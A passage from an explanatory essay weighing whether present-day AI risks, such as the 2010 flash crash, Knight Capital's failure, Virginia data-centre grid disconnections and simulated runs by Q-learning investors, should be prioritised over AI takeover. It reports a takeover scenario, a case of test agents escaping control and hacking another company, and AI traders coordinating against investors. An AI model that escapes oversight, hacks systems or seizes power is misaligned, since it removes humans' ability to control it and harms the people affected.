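# Trading crashes, grid failures and AI takeover: should present-day AI risks come before existential ones?

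## The two kinds of risk and the argument for putting the present first

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which to work on first. Some of these dangers have already happened. On 6 May 2010 a trading program sold over $4 billion of stock-index futures into an unsettled US market and helped set off a crash that spread to other markets within minutes, according to *Crash Cart*, Chilton's (2010) account for the US futures regulator. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that on 22 July 2026 data centres in Virginia drawing 3.8 gigawatts, about what four large nuclear reactors produce, unexpectedly disconnected from the power grid. Other dangers are still only scenarios. In the best-known one, a company builds an AI system that is far better than humans at planning, persuasion and research, its goals turn out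 to differ from what its makers intended, and it gains power over the world that people can't take back.

People often argue that failures like trading crashes and power losses should be researched before AI takeover. Testing this argument requires defining the two kinds of risk.

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. The program may be a ten-line script or a system that has learned from years of market data. Automatic grid control keeps electricity supply matched to demand from second to second, which is necessary because grids store little power. When the two differ, the grid frequency (the rate at which alternating current cycles, 50 or 60 times a second) drifts, and controllers at power stations raise or lower output to bring it back. Separate protection systems disconnect a line, generator or load when they detect a fault.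 These actions are automated because nobody has time to approve each one, which also means a mistake can spread widely before anyone steps in.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that sorts AI dangers by severity, classes a power outage in one region as a local risk, harm to huge populations that could still recover as catastrophic, and harm beyond recovery as existential. In a takeover scenario, AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. That could be existential even if nobody died, because humanity would have permanently lost its say over its own future. Existential risk from AI is a wider category than takeover. The survey also lists a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove, which a few humans might well run.

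### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Writers on AI usually call trading crashes and grid failures near-term risks and AI takeover a long-term one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that people used these terms for several different contrasts, sometimes within a single definition. One career guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by when society faces them and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

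This confusion has led to misunderstandings. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity, citing a survey in which experts didn't expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Etzioni was criticizing, had never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the dispute as actually being about how important and feasible it was to start work on the problem now.

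The words have also become dated. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed dropping them. The most respected forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years. Many of the people building it expect it this decade, so "long-term" is an odd label.

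Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced the two kinds of risk with four dimensions. Capabilities concerns whether the problem comes from today's systems or much more advanced ones, impacts whether the effects fall now or far in the future, certainty how well we understand the effects, and extremity how large they are. Each dimension is a scale, so a risk can fall between the extremes. They did not rate market crashes or blackouts, but their dimensions fit both fairly easily.

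| | Flash crash | Regional blackout | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing programs, some very simple | Existing control and protection equipment | Systems beyond today's; how far beyond is in dispute |
| Impacts | Prices mostly recover within minutes or hours; some traders' losses remain | Hours or days without power, with some lasting harm | Start date in dispute; the effects never end |
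| Certainty | Has happened; investigators can reconstruct it | Has happened many times | Has never happened; the case rests on argument, experiments and smaller incidents |
| Extremity | Financial loss, normally recoverable | Local, though people can die | As large as harm gets |

The crash and the blackout look alike in this table, and the takeover differs from both in every row, which is probably why people still use the old labels. But a risk can resemble the crash in some rows and the takeover in others. A blackout that lasted for months across a whole continent would need no new AI capability, yet it would kill people on far more than a local scale, and it is far less certain than a regional blackout. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of an algorithm already in use whose injustices lead to permanent inequality, so a present capability has a very long impact. They suspected that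 researchers had neglected such problems because neither camp claimed them.

So "near-term risk" is useful only if it means harm from systems that exist now or from successors with little new capability. Defined this way, the phrase describes the technology and leaves open how long the harm lasts and how bad it gets.

Capabilities and impacts are about time, while certainty and extremity are closer to motives. Certainty and extremity conflict because the largest harms tend to have the least evidence behind them. Researchers who care most about scale will accept more guesswork than those who care most about evidence. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the tension between certainty and extremity might be the main cause of the split between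 the two camps, but they also listed disagreements over whether we owe more to people alive today than to future people, how fast AI will improve, and whether anyone can do useful work now on systems that don't exist yet. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will work on AI and social justice whatever the odds of a takeover.

### What makes a failure an "AI failure"

The argument for putting present-day risks first also assumes that AI plays a part in present-day failures. ECO's *Um algoritmo assustado basta para colapsar as bolsas em segundos* (2026), an article in the Portuguese business press, attributes 60 to 70 percent of share trading in the US and the main world markets to AI. That figure is doubtful, because it is about what people usually quote for all algorithmic trading, including programs that follow fixed rules. AI's record of crashing markets goes back decades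 if every trading program counts as AI, but it is much shorter if only learning systems count.

A four-way test helps here. For any failure, ask what role the machine played.

In fixed-rule automation, a program follows instructions that a person wrote in advance. The 2010 selling program is an example. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it fed orders to the market at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. We can learn a good deal from it about speed and how markets connect, but very little about AI, because its rule was one line of arithmetic.

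In learned control, the system's behaviour came from training, so no person chose the rule it follows. In the study behind ECO's article, for example, four economists simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Some of these investors were Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which action brings the highest reward. Without being told to, all of the Q-learning investors withdrew, even when the fund's economic fundamentals were sound. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents related research on AI speculators that could coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices are rising. Results like these show what learned systems could do to a market, which is weaker evidence than a crash that one of them caused.

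An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions itself. The evidence here from finance is a warning by Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, that autonomous trading agents could amplify price swings if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The example of an actual failure comes from outside markets and grids. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, another technology company. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes that case and several later ones.

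Finally, AI can contribute to infrastructure failures through the electricity its computers draw, even if its software makes no decision that matters. In the Virginia event, for example, the utility's account in Shafaqna's *Sudden power outage at Virginia data centers* (2026) is that a transmission line failed, and the data centres' own controls disconnected them from the grid and started their backup power. Data centres also run ordinary cloud services, so not all 3.8 gigawatts should be attributed to AI.

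A single failure can fit more than one of these descriptions, but the distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better training methods, for example, would not have helped with either the 2010 program or the Virginia data centres.

### The priority argument

The case for putting the present first, which can be called the priority argument, has four premises:

1. Automated markets and power grids already fail seriously, and AI makes this worse.
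2. An AI takeover is speculative.
3. Proven harm should come before speculative harm.
4. Work on long-term risk takes attention and resources away from present harm.

Therefore, research should put present-day AI failures before takeover scenarios.

The first two premises are claims about the world, and the third is a rule for choosing. The argument needs the third because a person could accept the first two and still think a small chance of extinction outweighs any number of blackouts. The fourth explains why anyone has to choose, since the ranking would matter much less if money for one problem never came out of the budget for the other.

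*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about AI as an existential threat also make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. So showing that takeover is speculative is not enough to show that the money should go to trading systems and power grids rather than, say, malaria.

Versions of the argument are at least a decade old. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) described a camp that dismissed superintelligence (AI smarter than humans across a wide range of tasks) as premature. He quoted the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, who had called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), written in November 2025, months before the agent break-ins, gives a much fuller version. El Louadi divides AI risks into an observable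 level and a speculative one. He argues that sixty years of theorising about runaway self-improvement have produced no instance of it, and concludes that governance should turn to the observable level. He also says that fear of superintelligence misdirects policy attention and funding.

El Louadi's observable risks are job losses, bias and the concentration of power in a few firms, and Baum's near-term problems range from race and gender bias to self-driving cars. Neither uses crashes or blackouts as a main example. Markets and grids make a more interesting test, partly because their failures are sudden and measurable, and partly because they also appear on the other side of the debate. Writing in Undark's *AI Creators Want Us to Believe AI Is an Existential Threat. Why?* (2023), a law professor who thought the extinction risk was low still considered one route to catastrophe slightly more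 plausible than a hostile machine. In that scenario, people give AI vast control over infrastructure, defence and markets, and a series of freak events then leads to catastrophe.

The most visible supporters of putting present-day risks first come from AI ethics, the field that studies bias, privacy, misinformation and other harms of current systems, and from critics of the technology industry such as Meredith Whittaker, who has called existential risk a ghost story. Häggström, who sympathizes with those worried about existential risk, expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. They are rare even in that field's research papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify more than 3,500 papers and checked a portion by hand. Only 1.48 percent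 of the ethics papers rejected the safety field's framing outright.

Some engineers and investors reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. In September 2026 Ng was still calling extinction fears closer to science fiction than science and urging the industry to concentrate on practical engineering problems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. In the same article, the investor Steve Eisman accuses AI companies of manufacturing a crisis to get regulation that protects them. His accusation is about motives and neither supports nor weakens the four premises. The heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose a broad slowdown of AI development, but that alone doesn't make them supporters of putting present risks first, since one can oppose a slowdown without wanting more research on blackouts.

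Many people accept only part of the argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found five speakers who thought other catastrophic threats outweighed the threat from AI, two who rejected putting any probability on doom, and two who thought a distant timeline made the risk less urgent. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in Breakthrough Journal, questions doom probabilities and finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but acknowledges that they can do terrible damage.

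The firmest opponents of this conclusion work in AI safety, the field concerned mainly with keeping very capable AI under human control. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, considers replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though he says those are urgent too. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 percent, a figure that Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports with some exasperation. A few US politicians now rank the dangers the same way. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to make reining in the leading AI companies and banning artificial superintelligence its top priority.

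Others reject the choice between present and existential risks. Baum argued in 2016 that some actions address both. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) disputes the idea that they are two separate jobs. Its review of mostly peer-reviewed research found a great deal of safety work on systems already in use, such as making them robust against deliberate attack. If that's right, some of the money that the priority argument counts as spent on far-future risks already goes to present ones.

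## How automated trading produces sudden market crashes

To test the first premise of the priority argument for markets, one has to know a little about how an exchange works.

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which traders offer to buy or sell and the quantity at each price. Someone who wants to sell immediately takes the highest offer to buy, then the next highest, and so on down the list. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell and earn the small gap between the two prices. A market is liquid when the book has so many orders that a large trade barely moves the price.

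Suppose buyers are bidding for 500 shares at $10.00, 500 at $9.99, 500 at $9.98 and so on downwards. Someone who sells 1,000 shares uses up the bids at the top two prices, and the highest remaining bid is $9.98. If buyers had first cancelled four-fifths of their orders, leaving 100 shares at each price, the same sale would use up the bids at ten prices, and the highest remaining bid would be $9.90. The price would fall by ten cents instead of two, without any news about the company.

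A crash can develop when a fall in price causes more selling or less buying. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. Market makers who have bought on the way down reach the most they are willing to hold and start selling too. Other market makers switch off their programs because they no longer trust the prices. All of this leaves fewer buy orders, so the next sale lowers the price further, which triggers more stop-loss orders and drives away more buyers. The loop stops when enough buyers decide that the price is too low and are willing to hold what they buy. People could panic like this long before computers, but programs can repeat the loop many times before anyone works out what is happening.

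Market makers can struggle to absorb a large burst of selling. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) explain this in *The Flash Crash* with an earlier economic model, in which market makers keep their holdings small because being ready to trade at every moment is expensive. They studied four days of trading in May 2010 in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The 16 most active accounts, which they call high-frequency traders, together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, worth about $200 million. The 179 slower market makers together held at most about half that. On 6 May, a single seller wanted to sell 75,000 contracts.

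### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash and published their official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary that gives the sequence of events in New York time.

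Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 percent, and the buy orders waiting in the E-mini's book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual-fund group started the program that sold 75,000 E-minis, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program set its selling rate at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

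Under that rule, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If 100,000 did, it would try to sell 9,000. The rule makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy, but not when traders are passing the same contracts around, because volume then rises even though no one new wants to keep them.

The program's own sales also counted towards the volume. As a simplified example, suppose other trading is steady at 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands five times within the minute. Volume then settles at about 18,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells about 1,600 a minute instead of 900. If each contract changed hands more than about 11 times, volume would never settle, and the program would sell faster and faster until it had nothing left to sell.

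The same seller had made a similarly large sale within the previous year, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours to sell, while the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders and arbitrageurs. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis and sold either individual shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their selling spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. The high-frequency traders had built up about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them. As volume rose, the selling program sped up. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in four minutes.

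For about 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders mostly bought and resold to each other, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. They traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Buy orders in the book dropped to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 percent.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed. The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the rest, more than half of its total, by about 2:51, while prices were rising.

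Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause, and the fall triggered those pauses. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges might later cancel trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms came back with worse prices or smaller orders, and a significant number left the market completely. Sell orders kept arriving, many of them small investors' stop-loss orders. In some shares the only offers to buy were stub quotes, absurd placeholder prices that market makers post because the rules require them to quote a price at all times. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), whose paper *The Flash Crash* has the same title as Kirilenko's, cite the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50.

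By about 3:00 most prices were back to sensible levels. The crash had briefly erased nearly $1 trillion of market value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016), but the main indexes closed only about 3 percent down. MarketWatch reports that exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. A sale at half the 2:40 price did not qualify, so the investor got nothing back. Such extreme prices were rare, and over 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 went for within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

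The selling program, stop-loss orders and the exchange's pause were all automation that followed fixed rules. The high-frequency traders' programs are harder to classify because, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, researchers have no access to the specifications of the programs running that day. Some may have included machine-learned components, but none of the explanations of the crash depends on this.

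### The dispute over its cause

The regulators blamed a large, badly designed selling program in an already fragile market, but their own figures leave some doubt about how much the program mattered. In the 13 minutes before the pause, sellers who weren't just trading in and out sold over 80,000 contracts net, while the corresponding buyers bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, less than half of the sellers' total. Subtracting those sales leaves slightly more buying than selling, but that doesn't show the program was decisive, since some of the buyers probably came in because the price had fallen.

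Many commentators blamed high-frequency trading instead. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this by measuring how these traders' holdings changed from second to second and whether the pattern was different during the crash. They found almost no significant change while prices were falling. The traders kept doing what they normally did, trading in the direction the price was already moving. On the three days before the crash, they bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by its smallest step than in a second when it did not change, while ordinary market makers bought about 14 fewer. High-frequency traders were also more likely to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moved.

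That behaviour does little harm on a calm day, but in a falling market it pushes the price down faster and leaves slower market makers holding contracts that are losing value. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Their evidence is unusually detailed because they could see which account made each trade, but the data are confidential, and they doubted that other researchers would ever be able to check the results.

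Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the links between markets. The same US shares trade on a dozen exchanges, and arbitrageurs normally keep the prices together. They also connect a large seller to buyers elsewhere by buying from him in one market and reselling in another. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, argues that this connection weakened seconds before the crash, so the seller could reach only the buyers in his own market. The sign was that prices for the same thing drifted unusually far apart, both between the E-mini and SPY and between exchanges trading the same share. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares in which this happened first were also the first to crash.

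When the gap was widest, anyone could in principle have bought E-minis for over 1 percent less than SPY was selling for, but hardly anyone did. Yueshen and Menkveld estimate that this cost the mutual-fund group between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 percent of the value of its sale. This is good evidence that the links between markets had broken, but weaker evidence that the break caused the crash, because arbitrageurs may have stopped trading when prices became too wild to trust. The published version of their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, describes its evidence as "suggestive".

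In 2015 US authorities alleged that a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had also contributed to the crash. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. His program kept large sell orders a few steps above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that they almost never traded. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program ran for over four hours on 6 May and modified its orders more than 81,000 times. The orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini order book before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. He admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

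Aldrich and colleagues considered it highly unlikely that Sarao's spoofing caused the crash and sided with the regulators' original explanation. They examined every order in the E-mini book to the millisecond, including those that never traded, and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on where the price went next. But they couldn't rule out that some programs were monitoring the book for imbalances far from the current price and left the market because of them. Sarao's admission doesn't settle the matter either, because a defendant can admit that he distorted the book without knowing whether the market would have crashed anyway.

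These explanations are partly compatible, since a big sale in a thin market, traders who refuse to hold what they buy and arbitrageurs who stop trading could each have made the others worse. Nobody knows how much each contributed, because nobody can rerun the afternoon with one of them removed. The cause of the crash is therefore still uncertain, even though the crash itself is not. This matters for the argument that present-day risks should come first because they are certain, since researchers need to know the cause to design a remedy.

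### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 is much easier to explain, because almost all of it happened inside one company. Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

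Knight's SMARS system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange program aimed at small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on a feature called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop once the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the system and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

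A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges because it received no signal that the customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders it produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. After 45 minutes Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

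From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled", but these weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm hadn't linked that limit to any control that could stop trading. The screen that showed the firm's positions didn't display the limits, so anyone watching it had to remember them.

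Suspecting that the new code was at fault, the staff removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse by starting Power Peg on those servers too.

In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5 percent, so some traders got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones. But Knight bore most of the loss, and there was no market-wide spiral like the one in 2010. Under the four-way test, this is again fixed-rule automation. The SEC thought that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the incident.

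Ten years later, a trader's typing error caused a similar accident at Citigroup. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found in 2024 that the London trader meant to sell $58 million of shares on 2 May 2022 but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the other $189 billion through to a program designed to sell gradually over the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. He had been able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. A firm limit on order size would have helped, but better selling software would not have, because the program followed its instructions correctly.

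False information can also set off automatic selling. INSEAD Knowledge lists a flash crash in 2013 after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. A program that trades on news has to classify text and may have learned to do so from examples, so this crash could involve learned control. The other crashes don't appear to involve it. They are strong evidence that automated markets fail but weak evidence that AI makes the failures worse, although AI agents and trading programs that learn may change that.

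### Safeguards and how well they work

Regulators and exchanges have several ways of interrupting failures like these. A pre-trade limit blocks a bad order before it reaches the exchange. A kill switch stops a trading program, or a whole class of them, at once. Circuit breakers halt trading when prices move beyond a set limit, and price bands let trading continue, but only within a certain range.

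The United States already required pre-trade limits, the obvious safeguard against accidents like Knight's. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that brokers must block orders that are implausibly large or badly priced, that look like duplicates, or that would take the firm past a preset amount of capital. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's systems and concluded that they satisfied this rule. The department checked that existing controls worked as intended but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Most of Knight's controls acted on orders before they reached SMARS, so those controls could not catch the extra orders that SMARS then created.

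Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but didn't ask whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. In 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

A kill switch would have limited the damage if someone had used it early. Knight had no procedure for shutting SMARS down when it behaved strangely, and its technicians spent the 45 minutes looking for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. This suggests that the order to disconnect should depend on something simple, such as the size of an unexplained position, rather than on a diagnosis. One trading group at Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies when they broke limits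 on profit and loss.

But stopping one firm's programs is safe for the market only if the others carry on. On 6 May 2010, many firms' programs paused at about the same time. Each pause was a reasonable precaution for the firm, but together they removed the buyers the market needed. Requiring every firm to have a sensitive kill switch could therefore make failures like Knight's less likely and flash crashes more likely. I know of no way to avoid that trade-off with firm-level controls alone, which is why exchanges also use halts that stop everyone at once.

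Market-wide circuit breakers already existed in 2010, but the fall was too small to trigger them. Regulators later lowered the first threshold from a 10 percent fall to 7 percent. They also quickly introduced pauses for individual shares. From June 2010, trading in any S&P 500 company stopped for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five, MarketWatch reports. In 2013 US exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, which would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades. But a price band can easily miss faulty orders. Knight's own version blocked only orders more than 9.5 percent away from the market price, so it didn't stop millions of orders at ordinary prices, and it didn't cover the 212 customer orders.

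The best-known evidence that trading halts work is the five-second pause in E-mini trading, because the price stopped falling as soon as the pause ended. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more pauses like it, followed by an auction that brings buyers and sellers back together at a single price. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause caused the recovery. They found that reports of SPY trades arrived increasingly late during the crash, so traders were seeing old prices without knowing it. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling the reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. This happened shortly after the pause, so either event, or both, could have brought buyers back. They call this finding preliminary. Even if the pause did stop the E-mini's fall, it did not prevent the chaos in individual shares, which kept trading.

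A more serious objection is that halts can cause the selling they are meant to stop. A trader who expects the market to close soon has a reason to sell now, and that reason gets stronger as the price nears the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after 7 percent. The market closed early on the first day of the new system and again three days later, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the system that evening. Bad economic news was also driving prices down that week, so the system wasn't the only cause, but putting the two limits so close together gave investors who had just sat through a pause a strong reason to sell before the market closed for the day.

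US market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, without a comparable breakdown. The halts didn't stop prices from falling, and the S&P 500 closed 12 percent down on 16 March. This wasn't really a failure of the breakers, because investors had good reasons to think companies were worth less. A halt can help when confused buyers have withdrawn, as many had in 2010, and it helps most when traders know they will soon be able to sell again.

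## What learning algorithms and AI agents change in markets

A learning program develops its own trading rule from experience, unlike the selling program of 2010 and Knight's Power Peg code. Nobody can fully predict what that rule will do when other learning programs trade in the same market. Some researchers fear that such programs could all sell at once or stop competing without any explicit agreement. So far the evidence comes almost entirely from simulations, partly because AI still makes fairly few decisions in real trading.

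### What AI does in trading now

The most detailed account of current practice is *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that develops standards for trading firms. The review draws on discussions with FMSB's members. Trading firms most commonly use AI to produce an input for an ordinary program. For example, a model forecasts prices or trading volumes, and the program uses the forecast to decide when to send orders. Some firms go further and use AI to choose the exchange or to split a large order into smaller ones.

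FMSB found no trading system that ran without human supervision, and as far as it knew, nobody was trading directly with generative AI. In one of its example cases, a currency dealer uses a language model to turn news into a trading signal, but the model is too slow to handle the orders themselves. Every order also has to pass pre-trade limits, which contain no AI and so still work when the model is wrong.

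FMSB's members have an interest in regulators believing that all this is under control. In *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's Breeden (2026) similarly said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for low-risk tasks such as research, but her source was the FMSB review, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Surveys show that AI is widespread in finance but reveal little about its use in trading. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 86 percent of 196 firms used AI. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), put AI use at 75 percent, but the questions and the mix of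 firms have since changed. Its 118 respondents included 19 insurers, whose use of AI has no bearing on flash crashes. The same caution applies to a Cambridge survey that Seers (2026) cites, in which 52 percent of finance firms used agents.

The Portuguese press's figure of 60 to 70 percent for AI's share of trading probably comes from *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), where it refers to algorithmic trading based on machine learning. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't contradict FMSB, because a program that uses a single learned forecast might count as "based on machine learning". The number of trades decided by learned rules is unknown.

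### Learning to run for the exit

A Q-learning program records what it learns by trial and error in a table, with a row for each situation it can recognise and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds a Q-value, the program's current estimate of what that action earns in that situation. The program usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes it picks at random, since otherwise it would never discover that something else pays better. After each result it updates the value of the action it took:

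new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × reward

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much the latest result changes a program's estimate of an action's value. With α = 0.1, if the estimate is 1.60 and the action then earns 2, the program raises the estimate to 1.64. If the action earns nothing, the program lowers it to 1.44.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, used this rule in their simulation of investors withdrawing from a fund. Fifty investors hold one share each, and 30 of them can choose whether to redeem it now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that money quickly the fund has to use up assets worth 1.25, so every withdrawal costs the investors who stay. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

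(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

where θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1, measures how sound the fund's investments are. If nobody redeems, staying pays 2θ, which beats redeeming whenever θ is above 0.5. If the other 29 redeem, the fraction falls to about 0.65, and staying is better only when θ is above about 0.77. Between 0.5 and 0.77 the right choice depends on what everyone else does, as in a bank run.

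The Q-learning investors played this game 500,000 times in each of 25 separate training rounds, and each program experimented at random about 100,000 times per round. The other investors were copies of a large language model, DeepSeek's R1, and had no practice. Each copy read the same description of the game and gave its decision, and the researchers repeated this three times.

| Version of the game | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
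|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ and the fund never defaults | All redeem below one cut-off and all stay above it | Agree when θ is very low or high, split in between |
| The fund may default | All redeem, even when the fund is strong | Much the same as without default |
| Each investor sees only a private, slightly wrong estimate of θ | Some keep redeeming when they should stay | Mostly switch near the cut-off that theory predicts |

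The Q-learning investors withdrew from strong funds together only when the fund could default. In that version, θ is the probability that the fund pays at all, and investors who stayed get nothing if it doesn't. The average payoff is the same as in the version without default, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave the same way in both. The language models calculated the average and did so.

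The update rule explains why the Q-learning investors didn't. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else redeems. Staying pays 2 four times out of five, an average of 1.60, and it would take five defaults in a row to push the program's estimate from there to below the 1 that redeeming pays. If the other 29 redeem, staying still pays more on average, but only 1.05, and a single default cuts the estimate to 0.94. The program then redeems except when it experiments, which it does less often as training goes on, so it may never get the good results that would raise its estimate. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either. Each program that redeems also makes staying less attractive for the rest.

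The language models instead split in the middle range. Some redeemed and some stayed, even though they were identical, had the same instructions, and had the randomness of their answers set to zero. In their written reasoning, they made different guesses about what the others would do. Private estimates of θ made these guesses more alike, and the models then switched between redeeming and staying near the theoretical cut-off, which is about 0.57 by the paper's formula. A fund with θ between 0.5 and 0.57 would still suffer an unwarranted run, but that is a far smaller problem than the Q-learning agents' mass redemptions. This result comes from one language model in one game, so it would be rash to conclude that language-model agents in general don't herd.

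### Collusion without an agreement

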